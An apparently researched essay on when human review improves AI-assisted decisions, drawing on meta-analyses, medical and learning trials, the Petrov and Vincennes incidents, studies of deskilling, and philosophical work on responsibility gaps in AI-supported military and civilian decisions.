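*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). The combination beat both when people alone did better than the AI alone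 (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

This is roughly what the formula predicts, but whether human review helps doesn't depend only on the system's accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73 per cent) for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, still below the AI's own score. With photographs of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

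To raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent, the people looking at birds must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. The people reading hotel reviews must have overridden at least 5 per cent of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. They knew too little about fake reviews to tell when they were right to disagree with the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People with generative AI did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, from 171 comparisons). Results varied greatly between experiments. People and AI together did somewhat better when they handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other features of those experiments.

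AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and its authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses may also exaggerate the loss. In a small experiment, whichever of the person or the system scores higher has probably been a bit lucky, so comparing the team with that score makes the loss look slightly too large. An organisation also has to choose between the person and the system before it sees the scores.

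In medicine, the balance between doctors' and models' judgement shifts as models improve. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

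*From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial with 70 clinicians and a model set up to compare its assessment with theirs. Clinicians working with the model scored 82 to 85 per cent, depending on whether their opinion or the model's came first, while those with ordinary resources scored 75 per cent. The model alone scored 90 per cent. Its lead over the clinicians who worked with it could be due to chance, but the trial provides no evidence that they improved on the model.

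OpenAI found a similar change on its own medical benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, but they couldn't improve answers from April 2025 models. This is weaker evidence than the trials because GPT-4.1, one of the newer models, marked the answers, although OpenAI reported that the model's marks agreed with doctors' marks about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

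False overrides can be common. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people advised by a model that was 90 per cent accurate at detecting lies were only 76 per cent accurate themselves. By the formula, they overrode between 16 and 27 per cent of its correct judgements. Some may have been reluctant to call a stranger a liar on the model's advice. If they thought a false accusation was worse than a missed lie, rejecting the model's accusations could have been reasonable even though it lowered their accuracy.

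Other recent studies found that people did improve on a system that was better than they were alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether cases met the legal requirements for a judgment against a defendant who hadn't responded. The AI assistant alone did better than unassisted reviewers on every requirement, but reviewers who used it caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than both.

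In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people working alone answered just over a third of questions correctly, the best AI on each team about three-quarters, and the teams 81.7 per cent. Only 7.7 per cent of the teams' final answers differed from both AI answers, so the people probably contributed mostly by choosing well between the two, since they could recognise a good answer more often than they could produce one.

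People can also review only the answers most likely to be wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI answered the items it was confident about and passed the rest to people, who saw evidence it had gathered but not its verdict. Together they scored 91.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 for the AI alone. This fits the formula, because *a* is low among the doubtful items, there are many errors to correct, and reviewers can't change confident answers that were already right. The method works only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

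*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why results differ so much. A person who weighed all the evidence perfectly would never do worse with a system than without it, and would do better than the system alone unless the system's evidence already included everything the person knew. Real people misjudge how much their evidence overlaps with the system's. In the paper's comparison, GPT-4o was accurate enough to do better alone than with a person, while the weaker Llama-3.1-8b was near the level of accuracy at which a person begins to help.

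### Where the accuracy figure stops being useful

The argument for deferring to the system depends on knowing how accurate it is on the question at hand. A test result is an average over past questions, which may differ from the current one. According to *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, GPT-4 did significantly worse at diagnosing unpublished cases than published ones, perhaps because the published ones were in its training data. GPT-4 is an old model, but testing a new one still requires questions that it wasn't trained on.

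In war, an enemy will also look for conditions in which the system fails. Suppose the system is right 99 per cent of the time in testing but only 70 per cent of the time against decoys, and 5 per cent of real cases involve decoys. Its overall accuracy is then 97.55 per cent, and the reviewer who lowered accuracy when the system was right 99 per cent of the time now raises it to 98.0 per cent. This assumes that she catches errors caused by decoys as often as other errors, which is optimistic if she is looking at the same images the system used.

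There is some support for expecting people to do better than AI in unusual cases. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied experts who used AI (not a language model) to find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Experts working with the AI typically didn't beat the AI alone at marking individual events, but the researchers favour keeping the experts involved, partly because people cope better with cases unlike those the AI learned from.

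Some questions have no accuracy figure. A system can be right more often than an officer about whether a building is a headquarters, because that is a matter of fact, but whether a strike on it would be proportionate is a legal and moral judgement. A system could predict with measurable accuracy what most military lawyers would say, but a commander who disagreed with them would not have made a factual mistake, and refusing the strike as disproportionate would not be a false override.

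Acceptable risk is a similar question. The ratio of 1.65 comes from arithmetic, but somebody has to decide how many needless detours are as bad as one collapsed bridge. Where the law requires a person to decide, or an organisation has ethical reasons to have one decide, the AI can't be used alone. The useful comparison is then between people with and without the system, and on average they do better with it.

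The problem is harder when users ask about matters they don't understand, because they can't tell whether the system is more accurate than they are and so can't know that they ought to defer. But they are also poor reviewers. If *d* is close to zero, every false override lowers accuracy and nothing makes up for it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested whether people could improve on a model's answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence and was often wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers helped people considerably when the model was right, but didn't help them meaningfully when it was wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and much of the improvement disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

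So a user's limited expertise is a reason not to defer blindly to the system, but it doesn't justify asking that user to sign off on the answer. It would be better to send the answer to someone who can check it, or to record that the decision rests on the system's test results. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, warns that the illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. That seems right where people would have tested the system more thoroughly without the illusion.

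### Petrov in 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at its command centre, judged the report a false alarm, and the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* credits him with preventing a mistaken nuclear attack. Accounts differ on what he told his superiors. RFE/RL says he disobeyed orders to pass on the warning, while Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* says he reported it as a false alarm.

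Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm, as well as the gut feeling he is often remembered for. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also doubted the satellite technology. Ground-based radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The radar evidence was the most valuable of the three because it could have proved him wrong.

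A good overall record would have been a poor reason to believe the alarm. If a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the kind of attack it is meant to detect happens on one day in a million, then in a million days it gives about 100 false alarms and one real one. It is right on 99.99 per cent of days, but each alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. For the person on duty, *a* is that 1 per cent.

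Petrov was right, but we can't judge how good a reviewer he was from one case, because we don't know how often he would have dismissed a real attack. If the Americans had started an attack with five missiles, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss it.

### The *Vincennes* in 1988

When the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, all 290 people on board died. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the crew had rejected a correct identification by Aegis, the ship's combat system. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that people had to make that judgement.

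Aegis supplied accurate data. Its recordings show that the plane climbed steadily and transmitted only on Mode III, which civilian aircraft use and military aircraft can use too. But the captain, Will Rogers, heard that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards his ship.

The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter because an operator misread a signal. After the airliner took off, he left a separate identification device pointed at the airport in Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used. The device picked up a military signal, probably from a plane on the ground, and he attributed it to the airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule but didn't find it, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

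The crew reported that the plane was descending, but it was at almost 13,000 feet and still climbing when the ship fired its first missile. The man responsible for updating the air picture had become convinced that the plane was an F-14, and he kept calling out that it was losing height though his own display must have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on as fact, though a glance at his own display would have shown that they were false.

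Calling this algorithm aversion is therefore misleading, because nobody considered a machine's correct answer and rejected it. Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the large screens he was watching couldn't show altitude. He relied on people he trusted, who had stopped consulting the data.

The inquiry concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if the system's data had been his only source of tactical information. His superiors, who belonged to the organisation under investigation, disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the plane was flying towards the ship from an airfield that fighters used, hadn't answered warnings, and would have counted as "unidentified assumed hostile" even if nobody had called it an F-14. But the captain of the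 USS *Sides*, a frigate nearby, noted that the plane was at 11,000 feet, judged it no threat, and turned his attention elsewhere.

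## Does relying on AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

The reviewer who raised a system's accuracy from 95 to 97.05 per cent could do so because she knew the work herself. If, after some years of relying on the system, she corrected only 20 per cent of its errors instead of 60, accuracy after review would be 95.05 per cent. Her review would then add almost nothing, and nobody would know unless they tested her.

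There is fairly good experimental evidence that people often learn less when an AI system gives them the answers. The evidence that experienced people lose skills they already had is much weaker, and the results of the two most direct studies conflict. The ability that matters most here is catching a system's mistakes after depending on it for a long time, and researchers have hardly measured it.

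### Three claims and how to test them

Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of unaided practice. Writers often also use the word for doing worse while the AI is switched on, and for never acquiring the ability.

| Claim | Study that would test it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People do worse while using AI | Randomly assign people to do the same task with or without AI in the same session | People may put in less effort and still do the task as well |
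| People lose a skill they had | Measure them without AI before they adopt it and again afterwards, alongside people who never adopt it | A drop when the AI goes may only return people to their old level |
| People fail to acquire the skill | Randomly assign novices to learn with or without AI, then test everyone without it | Good scores during practice may be the AI's work |

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes research by Wiles and colleagues in which AI enabled non-technical consultants to do data-science tasks. The consultants could no longer do these tasks when they lost access to the AI, and Wiles and colleagues compared the effect to an exoskeleton. The consultants never had the skill themselves, so the finding is not evidence that they lost it. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments support only the first claim, because nobody tested the participants without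 the assistant a week later.

### Less effort while the AI is on

A 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, often comes up in discussions of deskilling, but it mainly measured effort. According to Shen and Tamkin, knowledge workers in the survey reported less mental effort and less confidence when they used generative AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites the survey when warning that people may get fewer chances to develop judgement and original thought.

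Relying on AI may weaken the skill needed to check it, but a survey of this kind can't show that, because the workers described their own effort and nobody tested what they could do unaided. Someone who uses a model to tidy up meeting minutes ought to report less effort. Gerlich's study of 666 people, summarised in *PAUSE* (2026), can't show it either. It found that people who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. AI may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike effortful thinking may use more AI.

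*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, recorded electrical brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays. Participants who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

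Weaker brain connectivity during the task is unsurprising when software writes many of the sentences, and it isn't a sign of damage. The last session is more relevant because former ChatGPT users wrote without it and still seemed less engaged. But only 18 participants remained by then (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026). In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also question whether the analysis is reproducible and how the brain recordings were processed, and they point out inconsistencies in the reported results. The study justifies a larger one but doesn't establish that people lost any ability to write or judge an essay.

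### Doctors with the software switched off

The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without this software before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

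In the three months before the AI software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it. This fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The centres switched the software on or off by date, so the doctors weren't reserving it for difficult patients.

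After the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with it and 22.4 per cent without it. Both rates were lower than before they had the software, but a study that began after its arrival would not have shown this decline and would have made the software look useful. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of such systems because the doctors in the comparison group might have been getting worse.

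The low rate with the software also suggests that something unrelated to AI may have reduced detection in both groups. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more people from the waiting list. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment missed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, which would have helped to settle this.

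The fall was also much steeper among the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The rate for the 14 male doctors dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for about two-thirds of that shortfall. Unusually high rates tend to fall when measured again, with or without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

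Even if the software caused the fall, three months seems too short for people with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to AI support may become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected help from AI. A lapse of attention would harm patients as much as a loss of skill, but it might be easier to reverse.

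Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested what happens when the software is taken away entirely, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

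| | Before (%) | With the software (%) | After its removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was reliably better or worse than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using the software on other days, so any deskilling may disappear some time after people stop using AI.

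This is the better design for finding a lasting loss, but the result doesn't rule one out. For the experienced doctors, the statistical range includes a fall to about 23 per cent. They also gained nothing measurable from the software, and people who hardly rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill because of it. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations an average of about 17 months after their first ones in the study. They might have improved over that time without any software, so a flat result could mean they missed some learning. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

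Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after the software arrived. That study lasted three years, however, so ordinary learning could again have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. For now, hospitals have a reason to monitor unaided performance, but the colonoscopy evidence doesn't show that experts steadily lose their skills when they use AI.

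### Learning with the answer at hand

Failure to acquire a skill is easier to test, because researchers can assign novices to different ways of learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). During practice sessions, one group used GPT Base, which worked like an ordinary chatbot. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their usual materials.

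Practice grades were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor "largely mitigated" this harm, but Bastani and colleagues do not claim in their abstract that GPT Tutor users did better without AI than students who had never had it. Grades achieved with AI were therefore a very poor guide to what students had learned.

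One objection is that a more accurate model might have done less harm. GPT Base answered the maths problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time, and students copied its mistakes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), American adults worked through 12 fraction problems with or without help from GPT-5, which had been given the correct solutions in advance. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

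Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. The second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, screened out such people beforehand with a short test taken without AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 against 77 per cent), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. So accurate AI answers can still reduce later performance, though probably by much less than the first experiment suggests.

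In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. But people chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The 37 people in the AI group who said they hadn't used it solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than the control group, though both had practised in much the same way. Some difference in ability or motivation evidently didn't show up in the initial test, and the same kind of hidden difference could help explain the lower scores of those who asked for answers.

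The AI users more likely missed practice that the others got, or lost patience when the help ended, than forgot fractions in fifteen minutes. They earned nothing extra for correct answers. The test came immediately after the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

Shen and Tamkin's trial for Anthropic comes closest to measuring the skill needed to check an AI system. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A random half could ask an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for help or for the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood Trio's concepts, could read code that used it and could find errors.

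Programmers who used AI scored 50 per cent on average and those who didn't scored 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them what errors look like. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

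Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group's screens and sorted the programmers by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Programmers | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked questions first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix the code | 4 | 31 | 24 |
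| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86 |

The programmers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI, and took no longer. Those who had the assistant do their checking scored worst. But the groups are tiny, and people who are struggling may ask for more repairs. The table therefore can't show that one way of using AI is better, though it is useful for deciding what to test next.

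Anthropic acknowledges that the sample was small and that a quiz taken minutes later may not predict skill months later. It also describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had written code for at least seven years. The trial measured what people understood after their first hour with something new, but did not test how many mistakes they could then find in a program written by AI.

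In this trial's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the no-AI participants recruited through one site used AI anyway, even after warnings. This is a reason for caution about other online experiments. Liu and colleagues also recruited online and only asked people not to use outside help, so cheating could have distorted their results in either direction.

Some trials have found no harm, or a benefit. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who trained with an AI code generator got 1.8 times as much of their code right during training as those who trained without it. When they later worked without the generator, they did about as well as the other group. A week later they did slightly better, though that difference could have been chance. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*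 (2024), Pardos and Bhandari gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the people given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none, but the difference between the two kinds of hint was not significant.

Records from everyday practice are also mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming. Ordinary users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had taken part in elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, those whose practice had shifted further towards AI tended to do better where the rules forbade it. However, such contests select people who have learned the skill, so these users would mostly be people who used AI to practise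 more rather than less. PAUSE describes a less encouraging analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on problems it could answer, and they later remembered less of that material in supervised tests.

The trials suggest that AI is most likely to impair learning when it does the part of the work that would have taught the skill. The people who still learned had usually worked on the problem themselves or asked for reasons, which takes time. All of the trials were much shorter than a career.

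### How officers learn to judge a plan

A commander often has to see that a plan will fail before anyone can prove it. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call this ability *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for quickly recognising a truth that most people would see only after long study. They argue that officers develop this ability, rather than simply being born with it, through education, operations and repeated practice in judging for themselves, and that AI can remove much of that practice.

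Officers get some of this practice from routine staff work. Suppose a captain estimates that a column of trucks will reach a river in four hours. It takes seven, and she learns that one narrow bridge can hold up everything behind it. Years later, as a colonel who has made dozens of such plans, she feels uneasy as soon as she sees a proposal to send two brigades down one road. If a language model had produced all those timetables, she might have signed equally good ones without ever developing that instinct. If staffs used language models as widely as Perry proposes, officers could miss much of this work.

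How convincing the argument is depends on how much the routine work teaches. The captain learned from her timetable because trucks then drove the route and she saw where she had been wrong. Reformatting slides for a morning briefing teaches very little about war, and an officer whose plans are never carried out may become more confident without becoming more skilled. It also matters whether an officer has to make the plan herself or could learn as much by examining the model's plan and then watching what happens. The programmers' results slightly favour making the plan, since those who had to fix their own errors were better at finding errors later. But the programmers spent only an hour with a software library, so their results are weak evidence about how people become commanders.

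No published study appears to have measured officers' unaided judgement before and after they began using AI, or to have compared officers who trained with it to those who trained without it, though unpublished measurements may exist. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring how AI affects its users. A former senior military official told the publication that the pace and urgency of deployment might explain the lack of monitoring.

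Existing data would be slow to reveal a problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and rarely show whether newcomers are acquiring them. Nearly all the senior officers who check AI-generated plans today learned to plan without AI. They could keep catching AI's errors for years while their juniors failed to learn how. A lieutenant who joined this year probably won't command a battalion for at least fifteen years. War could expose the problem sooner. Delaporte notes that enemies attack communications and power supplies first, and AI systems depend on both.

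The main reply is that people can use the time AI saves for better practice. Kahn argues that handing technical detail to a system could, "in a perfect world", let people spend more time on higher-level choices, such as whether an attack complies with the laws of war. A captain who no longer spends a day on one timetable might instead fight three short wargames and learn more from losing them.

The reply can be made precise. Suppose an hour of routine work teaches an amount *r*, an hour of harder practice teaches *R*, and the officer spends a share *u* of the time AI saves on harder practice. For every hour saved, she loses *r* and gains *uR*, so she learns more than before only if

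$$uR>r,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad u>\frac{r}{R}.$$

If an hour of wargaming teaches three times as much as an hour of staff work, at least a third of the saved time must go to wargaming to make up for the lost learning. The required share may be large for work on the timetable. Nearly any use of the time is an improvement when the work teaches almost nothing, such as reformatting slides.

Organisations often use saved time to produce more. The former official told Washington Technology that as a conflict goes on, commanders demand more and more targets. A staff that can write a plan in an hour may end up writing eight a day, with no time for wargames. The formula also assumes that officers can learn from the harder practice without first doing the simpler work, but an officer who has never planned a march might not understand why she lost the game.

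A staff college could test this within a term. It could randomly assign half of a class to write march plans and the other half to review plans written by a model. Both halves would see how the marches turned out in simulation, and the college would then count the planted errors each officer found in a new plan.

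## Who answers for a decision that an AI system shaped?

An officer who never learned to check a plan can still sign it, and her signature makes her answerable for it. Whether she also deserves blame if the plan fails depends on her knowledge and control. Matthias gives a standard form of these conditions in *The responsibility gap* (2004): people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose between suitable alternatives.

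A fluent system can weaken both conditions without reducing the officer's authority. When she read that her bridge could carry 70 tonnes, she didn't know that the figure was for another bridge, and the well-written answer gave her no reason to suspect it. She could have refused to sign, but if the staff had prepared only one route and the convoy was due to leave in five minutes, she had few alternatives.

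Not knowing is an excuse only for someone who couldn't reasonably have found out. Someone who had the engineers' survey on her desk, for example, should have opened it. Much of the disagreement about AI and responsibility is about what each person should have found out and whether anyone gave them the means to do so.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, and people who use the machine as described take over responsibility from the manufacturer. If a candle burns down its owner's house in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

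This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ways of assigning responsibility can't close.

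Language models don't fit this example exactly, because developers usually fix a model's weights before release rather than letting it retrain on each user's questions. But nobody can list in advance how a model will answer every question, so no manual can describe its behaviour the way a candle's instructions do.

But people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict each accident. We blame a bus company for skipping inspections even though it doesn't know which brake will fail. A supplier who knows that two answers in a hundred are fabricated can warn buyers, and a buyer who has read the warning can require a check. Matthias accepts part of this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers.

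He also rejects having an expert verify every output of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If an expert were available, he argues, nobody would need the machine. His objection is weaker for the many users of language models who can consult experts, but it still applies whenever an organisation buys a system to manage without them.

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) uses the gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He says we owe our enemies at least that much respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The more the aircraft makes its own decisions, the less fair it is to blame the programmer or the officer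 who sent it, and it is hard to see how the aircraft itself could be held responsible. Sparrow concludes that using the weapon is unethical if nobody can justly answer for such killings.

Decision support could answer this argument, but only if the person who approves the decision knows enough for the approval to mean something. Sparrow himself wrote that requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Villar, 2026) questions whether approval alone is enough, in discussing Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. Villar writes that the company's position may be ethically valuable, but that it seems to treat the mere presence of a human who authorises the attack as the central safeguard.

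Sparrow also expected the demand for speed to erode the requirement. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved but did not publish a US targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed. According to Bloomberg's story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't include them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

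### The person nearest the accident

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control over the failure. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open, and more cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

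The Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse. But the managers had known for weeks about the pipe the workers were trying to clear, and kept the reactor running. Engineers had built a control room that hid the information the operators most needed. Early reports said little about the managers or the engineers.

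Her article also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver had reportedly been streaming a television programme on her phone, so she was at least partly at fault, but a person at fault can still carry blame that belongs partly to others.

A sign-off rule can put office workers in the same position. The Straits Times reports that Amazon has told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This is a safeguard if the senior engineer has time to read the code, but one who receives 60 changes a day is mainly there to take the blame for errors.

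### Can a commander delegate responsibility?

Military writers often reply that commanders answer for everything they delegate, so there is no gap in responsibility. Kuennen (2023), in *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, describes a workshop in El Paso at which cadets, students, philosophers and Air Force personnel discussed a target-identification tool that had contributed to civilian deaths. They debated for half an hour whether the analyst, the developers, the senior leaders or the operator was most responsible. Then a young security officer said, as if it were obvious, that it was the commander. Kuennen, an Air Force officer, largely agrees, because although AI spreads the work over many people, the commander has final authority over its use.

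Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* compares a commander who uses AI to a Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship negligently collides with another. The Navy removes her from command because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Filler attributes any accountability gap around AI to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not to the technology. He adds that commanders must not use a system if nobody can reliably understand its behaviour in the conditions at hand.

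Holding commanders responsible even for what they didn't know settles who must explain a decision and who may lose a command over it. Armies have good reason to be this strict, since an officer who could avoid blame by pleading ignorance would have a motive to stay ignorant. But removing a captain from her ship is different from convicting her of a crime, and the rule doesn't show that she knew enough to deserve a conviction. An institution can also make amends when nobody takes the blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability, and no court ever tried the crew of the *Vincennes*, the ship that shot it down.

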